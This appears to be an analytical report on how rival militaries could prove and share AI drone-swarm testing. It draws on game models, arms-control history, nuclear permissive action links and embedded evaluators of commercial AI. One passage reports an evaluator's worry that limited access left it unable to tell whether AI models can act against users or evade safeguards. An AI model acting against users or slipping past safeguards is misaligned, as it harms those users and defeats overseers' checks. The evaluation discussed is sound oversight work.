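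Whether restraint can survive therefore depends on whether the contest has a next round. In the game played once per generation, at a 30% risk, each state has to give the next generation at least 70% of the weight of the current one, even if breaches come to light after a single generation. States that see a 40% chance that this generation will settle the contest for good can give the next one at most 60%, however patient they are. The drone war in Ukraine looks like a contest with many rounds, since each side answers the other's advances within months. The warning from the one-shot game is a better guide to a race for an AI system that gives its first owner lasting control, because that race doesn't look like it would have many rounds.

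*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a possible situation in which two countries choose only once whether to race or pause. Both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it. Neither can punish the other in a later round. Information about the rival's intentions can still help, because a country that expects its rival to pause wants to pause as well.

### When the visible conduct is testing

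In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, competitors choose only their speed, not how much to test. The safety threshold rises by itself, and everyone can see it. For a drone swarm, the nearest equivalent to this threshold is the set of conditions in which a military's own tests support trusting the swarm. Each military extends that set through its own work, mostly out of sight.

If each side keeps testing for as long as the other does, both can improve their drone swarms as fast as their tests permit. But a side that sees only its rival's capability may punish progress that this bargain allows. Suppose that A's swarm grows from 50 drones to 200 in a year. This is rapid but careful progress if A's testing kept up, and a breach of the bargain if it didn't. B can't tell which, and if it responds to speed alone, it will cut its own tests even if A never cut any.

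When the game is played once per generation, B can follow the grim trigger knowing only whether A tested fully, not how many drones A's swarm contains or how far they fly. Two equally capable states could therefore each confirm that the other tested fully without learning that their capabilities are equal.

This holds for a standing rule, but not for every kind of information about testing. In the one-shot model with private information, stronger states choose more safety, so at an enmity of e = 1 a rival that sees a safety level of 0.9 can infer a capability of 1.8. Information about how much testing a state chose for a particular swarm could therefore reveal how confident it is of winning. A rule that applies to every swarm, such as requiring an operational test before any substantive update reaches the field, reveals much less when it is adopted before anyone knows how this swarm will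 turn out.

The observation lag is probably much longer for testing than for capability. Satellites and attachés detect new launchers and larger exercises within months. A published manual is visible on the day it appears, but a decision to ignore it may stay hidden until an accident or a leak, and perhaps forever. At a risk of 30%, four generations of concealment are enough to make cutting tests worthwhile. Testing is still the better thing to watch, but a promise to test for as long as the rival tests will be hard to enforce unless something shortens the lag, such as access for outside evaluators.

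The punishment is also unattractive because B responds to A's carelessness by fielding badly tested swarms of its own, which endanger both sides' soldiers. The threat is credible in the game because, unless the risk is above about 92%, B's best response to a rival that cuts testing is to cut testing too. A real government would have other options, such as suspending an agreement or withholding information in return. These would probably be safer, but the models don't include them.

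### What people do when they can see a rival's moves

Conditional restraint requires competitors to respond to what they see. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, offers some evidence that people do. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Both players moved simultaneously each round, and the unsafe move took a player half a step further than the safe one and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

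A winner could later lose all its earnings from the race. The probability of this rose with its share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The results supported neither of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time on average. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no such link. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, chose the unsafe move 64% of the time.

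Among the other patterns the researchers looked for, the clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move just after their opponent had. The coefficients in the two fullest versions of the analysis are 0.61 and 0.64, which means that after an opponent's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled for a player who had moved safely the round before. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. Being behind was more weakly linked to unsafe moves, and people who opened with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later.

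The estimated strength of the response to the opponent depends on the analysis. In the preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model may understate the response, since a pair could have become reckless because its members copied each other. But the paper warns against treating any of these patterns as cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players did before.

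The experiment suggests that people react to a rival's visible conduct. But because every participant could see the opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, the experiment can't show whether visibility made them act more or less safely. Testing that would require running the same race with the opponent's moves hidden or delayed for some pairs.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to their opponents. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. These results are only weak evidence about governments, but they are a reason not to assume that any competitor who sees careful conduct will respond with care.

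A player who copies the opponent will copy unsafe moves as well as safe ones. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies for their game: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after opening with either a safe or an unsafe one. Two copiers who open with the same move, safe or unsafe, repeat it until the race ends. If only one opens safely, they take turns being unsafe for the whole race.

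Even players who see every move can fail to sustain restraint when a half-step lead takes the whole prize. Always playing safe is never an equilibrium among these strategies, because an opponent can take one unsafe step, play safe after that, and win by half a step at very little risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium, even though each would expect 59 points if both played safe and gets only about 27 when neither does. The game played once per generation didn't have this problem, because a state had to either test fully or cut testing throughout, so it couldn't take a single unsafe step.

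Statements about testing can also lead rivals to skip steps that no one else has skipped. A foreign planner could have read Anduril's remark about leapfrogging parts of the testing process as permission to do the same.

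## What openness about testing gives away, and how it could be believed

If State B wants State A to believe that it tests its drone swarms properly, it could let A's inspectors watch. A would then learn of skipped tests within weeks, which would give conditional restraint a much better chance of lasting. But the inspectors would also learn what the swarms do badly. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*, in which information that proves good conduct may also help an enemy fight. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls it the main obstacle to arms control. The paper's theory is about limits on weapons, but most of it also applies to promises about testing.

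### Open enough to trust, closed enough to be safe

In the model, A and B are dividing something they both want. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B can open itself to monitoring or stay closed. If B accepts A's offer, it can pay a cost c to try to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and everyone can then see B's new weapons. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability d.

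Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm, and A either puts up with this or takes its costly action. Both outcomes waste resources. Let S be the total that the two sides would save by agreeing. B can stay closed under a deal, leaving A to rely on its own spies and satellites, only if

δ(p + d(1 − p))S ≥ δpG − c,

where δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period, and G is how much better off B would be with new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The left-hand side is the most that A can offer B for its restraint, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light.

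For example, suppose the prize is worth 1 per period and 10 in total (δ = 0.9). An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 10% of the time, and each side would get 4 from a fight today. New weapons would raise B's payoff from a fight to 8, so G is 4. A would rather tolerate B's arming than fight over it, so S is only what B would have spent on arming, about 0.53. A deal then requires A to detect half of B's failed attempts. If new weapons would raise B's payoff only to 7, detecting 29% would be enough.

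When A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can admit inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, no matter how much B could gain by cheating or how slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave A no worse off than having no deal, because B would have armed without a deal anyway.

Real inspectors learn other things too, and these can improve A's prospects in a fight. In the example, A expects 4 from a fight while B is closed. A deal with inspections can hold only if what the inspectors learn raises this to no more than about 5.7. Above that, no division of the prize will stop both A from exploiting what it has learned and B from throwing the inspectors out. If every level of inspection that would catch enough cheating raises A's expected payoff from a fight past this limit, the two states can't make a deal,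 although both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman add in an appendix that without a deal, B stays closed to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which everybody already knows about. Similarly, a state that keeps its test results secret may have tested very well.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security, including his palaces and the offices of the agency that both guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger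 the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have let inspectors go anywhere if their visits hadn't endangered the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. This seems too confident, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which would have been a good reason to refuse permanent inspections.

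The evidence from the years between the world wars is clearer, because the same governments accepted limits on one kind of weapon and rejected them on others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain didn't want inspectors. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if it learned how weak Britain was. An army that had tested its AI badly would have the same motive to hide its weakness from allies as well as possible enemies.

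Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missiles without its help. Satellites couldn't reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so the treaty needed inspections. The United States initially proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either.

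The Americans then proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor to check the missiles leaving it. The sensor would reveal whether a missile was a banned type, but not the technical details of the permitted missiles made in the same plant. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides concluded the treaty in 1987. The treaty is a useful precedent for proving one fact about a weapon without revealing the rest. It is a weaker test of the theory, because leaders who wanted a treaty would also have been inclined to decide that inspections were harmless.

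Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They found the trade-off in these races, but the figure doesn't show how much of the spending it caused.

### What each disclosure proves and exposes

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, military AI is hard to inspect safely. The trade-off between allowing inspection and protecting secrets is worst for things that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and kept close to other secrets. A drone swarm's software has all four traits. The logs of its test flights may also record how well its sensors work and which targets it looks for.

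A promise to test is easier to prove than a promise not to arm in one respect, because a state can present evidence of testing itself, at a place it chooses. Iraq had to show that it had no weapons anywhere, which is why the inspectors wanted to see the palaces. But a state can also choose to present its best-tested swarm, so a rival needs some assurance that the evidence covers what the army actually fields.

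The table below ranks seven things a state could disclose, from least to most revealing. The ranking is a judgement and depends on how detailed each disclosure is. For example, a vague incident report may reveal less than a very specific test standard.

| What the state shows | What it proves about testing | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy texts | What the rules require | Very little, apart from gaps in the rules |
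| Test standards | How hard it should be to pass | Which conditions the testers expect in war |
| Staffing and time spent on tests | That the state paid for testing, though not that it tested well | Its timetable and priorities |
| Incident reports | That testers look for faults and record them | Past faults, including any that remain |
| Operating limits | That somebody tested far enough to find them | The conditions in which the system is weak |
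| Raw results | Which tests the military ran and how they turned out, if the records are genuine | How often the system fails, and when |
| Access to the system | How the system behaves when outsiders test it | Nearly everything, including how to copy or defeat it |

Each step down the table exposes more, but does not always provide more proof of good practice. Somebody with access to the swarm can test it, but can't tell from the swarm how its owner tested it or whether the owner will test the next update. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the finished model is insufficient for commercial AI, because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo evaluates AI models for a living and so has an interest in getting deeper access, but the argument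 is sound for weapons too.

Staffing and test time seem like good things to disclose because they cost real money and expose no faults, but they do reveal timing. In the logistic model with bitter rivals, information about B's testing mattered to A mostly because it helped A estimate when B would be ready. If B announces that it will test until June, a close rival may aim for May. B could avoid this by reporting its test hours only after the swarm enters service.

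Incident reports also become safer to share over time. Once B has fixed a fault, the report is of little use to an enemy, but it still shows that B's testers looked for faults and recorded what they found.

### How often a swarm fails in fog

Suppose B's swarm fails on 2% of flights in clear weather and 30% in fog. Publishing the 30% figure would be fairly good evidence of honest testing, because B could know it only from many real or simulated flights in fog, and a state that made up a figure would probably choose a lower one.

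A's generals could use the figure as well. They can expect the swarm to fail 6.2% of the time if they attack on a random day, but 30% of the time if they wait for fog.

Some of what tests would reveal is already known. The Russian advance on Pokrovsk, for example, showed that daylight cameras work poorly in fog. Publishing the details that are harder to guess would do the most damage, such as how thick the fog has to be and whether it makes a drone turn back or attack the wrong vehicle.

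B might try publishing only the average of 6.2%. But suppose A has watched enough displays to put the failure rate in clear weather at about 2%, and knows from B's published test standard that 15% of test flights take place in fog. It can then work out the missing number:

(6.2 − 0.85 × 2)/0.15 = 30.

Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can allow unintended inferences of this kind. B therefore has to consider everything it has already published before it adds another figure.

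B could more safely disclose that it made 400 test flights in fog, that its testers then set a minimum visibility for launching the swarm, and that commanders may not launch below it. B would keep the minimum and the failure rate secret. A would learn that B had looked for the problem and had a rule for dealing with it, but would not learn when to attack. However, any state can say it made 400 flights, so this disclosure would be much easier to fake than an embarrassing failure rate, which is believable partly because a state would be reluctant to admit it.

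### Signals that a careless state can't afford

A state can easily publish a testing policy or sign a declaration on responsible military AI, whether or not it follows them. A *costly signal*, by contrast, is an action that is worthwhile for a careful state but too burdensome for a careless one, so observers can tell them apart.

Suppose A's trust is worth 10 to B. Publishing a policy costs B 1 whether B is careful or careless, so B would publish either way and A would learn nothing. A new test range might cost 6, but that too is the same for both, and a careless state could build one and hardly use it.

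Suppose B invites A's observers to choose the day and the weather for a demonstration. The demonstration would expose secrets that B values at 4. If B is careless, it also runs a 60% risk of a public failure, which would be a loss of 15, so its total expected loss is 13. Only a careful state would send the invitation. But if the exposed secrets were worth 12, a careful state would refuse too, and A could no longer learn anything from a refusal, which was roughly the situation with Iraq.

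Delay is another possible signal, because a competitor that delays gives up some speed. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Outsiders largely have to take the companies' word for why they slowed down. With weapons, a rival might see that a swarm entered service six months late but be unable to tell whether the army spent those months testing or waiting for engines.

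### Outside evaluators

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and reveal only whether it was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because the rival learns what it needs to know without learning any secrets. But both sides have to trust the inspector. One may suspect it of bias, and the other may fear that enemy spies will infiltrate it, as American spies reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

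Evaluators of commercial AI have already attracted attackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, reported that somebody stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and that attackers systematically probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation holding several armies' test results would presumably face much more capable attackers.

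Competing AI companies have admitted the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report.

Two companies went further in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Сизов (2026) gives the detailed terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*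 named four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
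|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and records of earlier runs | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
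| Right to publish | The company has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Under all three agreements, the evaluators may say publicly how redactions affected their work. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends, and Transluce takes no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

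METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

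A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

A foreign defence ministry would be in much the same position as that committee. It would have the evaluator's conclusion, a description of what was missing, and its own opinion of the evaluator. This is still better than having only a published manual, because an evaluator with access can contradict the military it is inspecting.

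How much an outside evaluation helps depends on the evaluator's access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo as saying that OpenAI narrowed the pilot's scope, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If an evaluator can report such limits, readers can at least discount its findings accordingly.

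An evaluator that reports only whether a state complied is useful if compliance is a clear matter of fact. Cotra argues that research on the risk of losing control of AI isn't yet mature enough for that, because there are no settled methods of measurement and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. An evaluator could confirm that an army ran an operational test before every substantive update. But whether the test was hard enough would remain a matter of opinion, and a suspicious rival has little reason to accept somebody else's opinion. An agreement between rivals would therefore do better to start with the rule that every substantive update must be preceded by a test.

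The comparison with companies has limits. Anthropic and OpenAI were protecting themselves mainly against competitors and misuse, and they can enforce confidentiality in court. An army would be protecting its soldiers, and a lawsuit couldn't undo a leak. The army would probably insist on approving the inspectors, as OpenAI does, but its rival would object to inspectors the army had picked. Outside evaluation of AI testing remains a proposal for rival militaries.

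### Testing something together

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking the agreed limit on underground tests. Rival armies could do something similar with AI by testing the same commercial drone with software that neither uses in war. Each would see how the other plans its flights, records failures and decides when to stop.

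A joint exercise would expose test methods but no weapon. It would also help the two sides agree on what counts as a failure, without which exchanging results would mean little. But it would prove only that the rival knows how to test. A military could perform very well in the exercise and still rush its own swarm into service. The nuclear measurements were more informative because each side measured a real explosion set off by the other. Joint AI tests between rival militaries are still only an idea, as are outside evaluators.

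### Proving that a test took place

The sensor devised for the INF Treaty revealed one fact about a missile and concealed the rest. Software can do something similar with test records.

The simplest is a *cryptographic commitment*. B runs each test record through a standard function that turns it into a short digital fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprints and keeps the records private. If B later alters a record, it will no longer match its published fingerprint. Suppose B does this for 1,000 flight records, but 100 of them are blanks for flights it never made. If A picks 20 at random for a neutral evaluator to inspect, the evaluator has an 88% chance of finding at least one blank, and A never sees the flight data.

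Commitments of this kind are routine in computing. They prove that nobody has changed a record since B sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. A can check some real flights against its own radar or satellite data for the recorded time and place. That doesn't work for simulated flights, which make up much of a swarm's testing.

A *zero-knowledge proof* could help with those. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the secret data used in it. B could use one to show that its sealed software passed 95% of a sealed set of simulated flights, without revealing either. Cryptographers have produced such proofs for neural networks that classify images or generate text, though making the proof takes far more computing than running the network. Simulating a whole swarm in bad weather is a much larger calculation, and using these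 proofs to reassure a military rival is only a proposal.

The proof also wouldn't show whether the flights were difficult. A neutral evaluator could supply them, which would stop B from choosing easy ones or training on them beforehand. A shouldn't supply them, because even if it learned only whether the swarm passed each test, it could work out the visibility at which the swarm fails. Ten tests, each halving the range of possible visibilities, would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The evaluator would have to choose a varied set of flights and publish a single overall result.

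The last difficulty is showing that the drones run the software that passed. An evaluator could read the fingerprint from a few drones chosen at random and compare it with the published one, but that requires physical access to the weapons and trust in the device that reads it. Every update also changes the fingerprint, so B would have to repeat the proof each time. If updates arrive within hours or days, as Shanahan expects, the evaluator would need to visit often or accept that some drones are running software nobody outside B's army has checked.

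## What the sharing of nuclear safety technology shows

Besides proving that it tests its own drone swarms, State A could show State B how to test better, since a badly tested swarm of B's might attack A's troops by mistake. The United States has faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines four occasions on which the United States could have helped a rival keep its warheads under control. It helped on two of them.

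### Locks and sensors

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop a thief, a rogue officer or an ally from using the weapon without permission. Around 1960, American inspectors visited allied airfields in Germany and Turkey and found ready-to-use American nuclear bombs on aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

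The earliest locks were simple devices, such as a three-digit combination lock and an electrical switch that opened when somebody entered four digits. Later PALs sit deep inside the weapon and disable it after too many wrong codes. Some have a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anybody cuts through it. The designers wanted to defeat even a thief who had full drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. To add a lock like that, an engineer has to know how the rest of the weapon works.

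An *environmental sensing device* keeps a weapon from arming until it has detected the forces of its intended flight. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, a period of free fall and then deceleration. A warhead that falls off a lorry doesn't go through that sequence, and a thief would need the missile too in order to arm it. The sensor has to match a particular weapon, so anyone who helped a rival design one would learn a lot about how the rival's missile flies.

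### Two transfers and two refusals

| Rival | Period | Main channel | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Public description of the idea | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Contacts between weapons laboratories | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Talks between officials | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Regular exchanges between weapons laboratories | Shared |

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described permissive action links (PALs), which block unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Soviet Union could adopt the idea without giving Americans access to its warheads. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons the United States could share it: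 both sides gained from preventing an accident, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

China asked for help with PALs well before 1990, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, toured the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought back a request for the technology. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a weak reason, because the treaty counts China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-armed state. It only forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them.

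In 1994 the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began cooperating. The Chinese scientists were interested in warhead safety, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration, held in Beijing in June 1998, of ways to guard and account for these materials. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the contacts between the laboratories stopped.

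Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped it guard its nuclear sites but withheld permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle in Pakistan's case, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-armed state. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a *backdoor*, a hidden way for the United States to disable the weapon.

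Russia got much more help. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

### Ideas and know-how

Ding attributes this pattern to the complexity of the technology. Hostility doesn't explain it, since the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs at one of the worst moments of the Cold War and refused China when relations were much better. A state can share a simple device as an idea, and the rival's engineers can build their own version. A complex device is built into the weapon, so explaining it usefully means explaining the weapon too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, writes that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, since both sides risk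 exposing sensitive information.

Complex devices also depend on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pick up on the job and can't fully write down. According to Hecker (2026), Chinese weapons scientists who had trained in the United States brought home fairly little specific information about weapons, but they did bring working habits, such as how to check a computer model against experiments. China's nuclear weapons academy now has its own graduate school, with 1,266 students at the end of 2021, partly to keep such know-how from disappearing as older scientists retire.

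Regular contact between engineers passes on this kind of knowledge and, in Ding's account, builds the trust that the exchange requires. Such contact is also the best way to ease the fear of backdoors. That fear arises when a state installs a rival's hardware instead of building its own lock from an idea, because it then has to trust the people who made the hardware or understand it well enough to check it.

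The four cases fit this argument, but they also fit others. By Hecker's count, the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45. American scientists could work with Russians as equals who already knew most of what the Americans might reveal, while Chinese scientists had more to learn. The United States also had an unusually urgent reason to help Russia, because the collapse of the Soviet Union had left it with a huge arsenal and little money.

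Trust between engineers may be necessary for sharing a complex device, but in the Chinese case it was not sufficient. In 1990 China let five Americans visit Lop Nur, even though three of them were associated with intelligence analysis. Hecker spent part of October 1994 with Chinese weapons scientists and found them candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. The engineers got on well enough to plan joint work on warhead safety. But officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea, and they put a group drawn from six departments and agencies in charge of the contacts.

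The officials' worry had some basis. In 1999, an expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. Hecker thinks China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories work, because that knowledge lasts longer. If he is right, the legitimate contact that might have made Chinese warheads safer would also have taught China how to run a better weapons laboratory. The Jeremiah panel still urged a proper assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible value for safety, but the government ignored this advice.

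Restarting the contacts proved very hard. In the mid-2000s the Chinese general in charge of the weapons programme wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, because much of the Chinese public now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements. Nobody wrote the letter, and direct cooperation between the weapons laboratories has not resumed.

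It isn't clear whether the American refusal kept PALs out of Chinese weapons. In a 1994 white paper, Hecker and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with them. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had been working together since about 1992, but the open Russian sources that Hecker later reviewed mostly describe science relevant to weapons, not safety devices. If Russia did help with PALs, the United States gave up a chance to learn about Chinese warhead safety without keeping the technology from China.

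### When safer weapons invite more risk

American policymakers also withheld PALs from Pakistan because they feared that firmer control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, raising the overall risk. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, extends this objection to AI. It compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may lead people to drive faster. More reliable AI could help China compete, and could also tempt it to put better but still unreliable systems into weapons.

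The history of the American locks gives the objection some support. The US military resisted PALs for a long time, then accepted them because it could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. But the bombs in Germany and Turkey were on alert before they had locks, and adding a lock to a weapon that is already on alert makes it safer. The objection is strongest when fear of an accident keeps a state from adopting a more dangerous posture. American analysts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, a precaution that locks could have led it to abandon.

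The same reasoning applies to drones. Suppose B's swarm attacks the wrong target on 5 flights in 1,000, and better testing cuts that to 1 in 1,000. If B's commanders then fly the swarm near the border ten times as often, the number of wrong attacks doubles. If they were going to fly it that often anyway, better testing prevents four fifths of the wrong attacks. A should find out how B already uses its swarms before deciding whether helping is dangerous.

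### Which AI tests could travel as an idea

A general test protocol resembles an early PAL. Each of its rules can be stated in a sentence, such as that testers should hold back data the developers have never seen, or retest a system after every substantive update. B's engineers can apply these rules to their own swarm without showing the swarm to anybody.

Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar ranking for research on AI safety in general. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification research than on evaluations and shared infrastructure. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much. One of their examples, a common definition of an AI incident, would suit armies well.

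Software for running tests is harder to share. If A gave B a program that simulates flights in fog, B might suspect that the program hid certain failures or sent the results back to A. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same problem for verification tools that rivals build together. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. That would help with backdoors, but the transparency–security trade-off would remain, because an enemy could learn from a public simulator which conditions A's testers worry about.

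A test of a specific targeting model is closer to a late PAL. Suppose A tests whether its model can tell tanks from decoys by using 10,000 thermal images taken with its own cameras. The images would be a poor test of B's model if B's cameras work differently, and they would show B which decoys A has thought of. Much of the skill also lies with the testers, and A couldn't send that skill along with the images. For example, they have learned from failed flights when simulated fog is too unlike real fog.

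B could also train its own model on the images and get a better weapon. RAND gives a similar example, in which a test of how well a system can carry out cyberattacks also serves to train it to do so. PALs lock a nuclear weapon without making it more powerful, so in this respect AI tests are harder to share than PALs were.

The RAND commentary, published in January 2025, therefore advises the United States to avoid giving technical help and to talk with China about risk-management protocols and incident reporting. It covers AI in general, but one of the dangers it discusses is a crisis caused by the failure of an autonomous weapon. It concedes that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of the same technical secrets, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. It also predicts that the United States would learn something from such talks, since all three of China's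 AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

This seems right for ideas that are simple enough to share now. The commentary also presents modest talks as a possible way to build the relationships needed for deeper cooperation later, but the Chinese case is discouraging. RAND attributes the failure to share PALs with China partly to a lack of earlier engagement, but scientists from the two countries had been meeting for years. The United States then confined the programme to its safest topics. Hecker had recommended including basic research, because scientists come to trust each other by working on it together. He hoped that success in the permitted areas would lead to cooperation on warhead safety, but Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists because the programme was so narrow, even before the Cox Report. Talks about protocols may never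 progress to the harder tests if the people who run those tests don't take part.

### Having a lock and using it

Sharing a safety device doesn't show that a state uses the device itself. A Soviet analyst who heard about McNaughton's speech could have concluded that American weapons had locks, or soon would. Twelve years after the speech, when a conflict broke out between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. Former launch officer Bruce Blair said the unlocking code at American missile silos was set to eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denies this.

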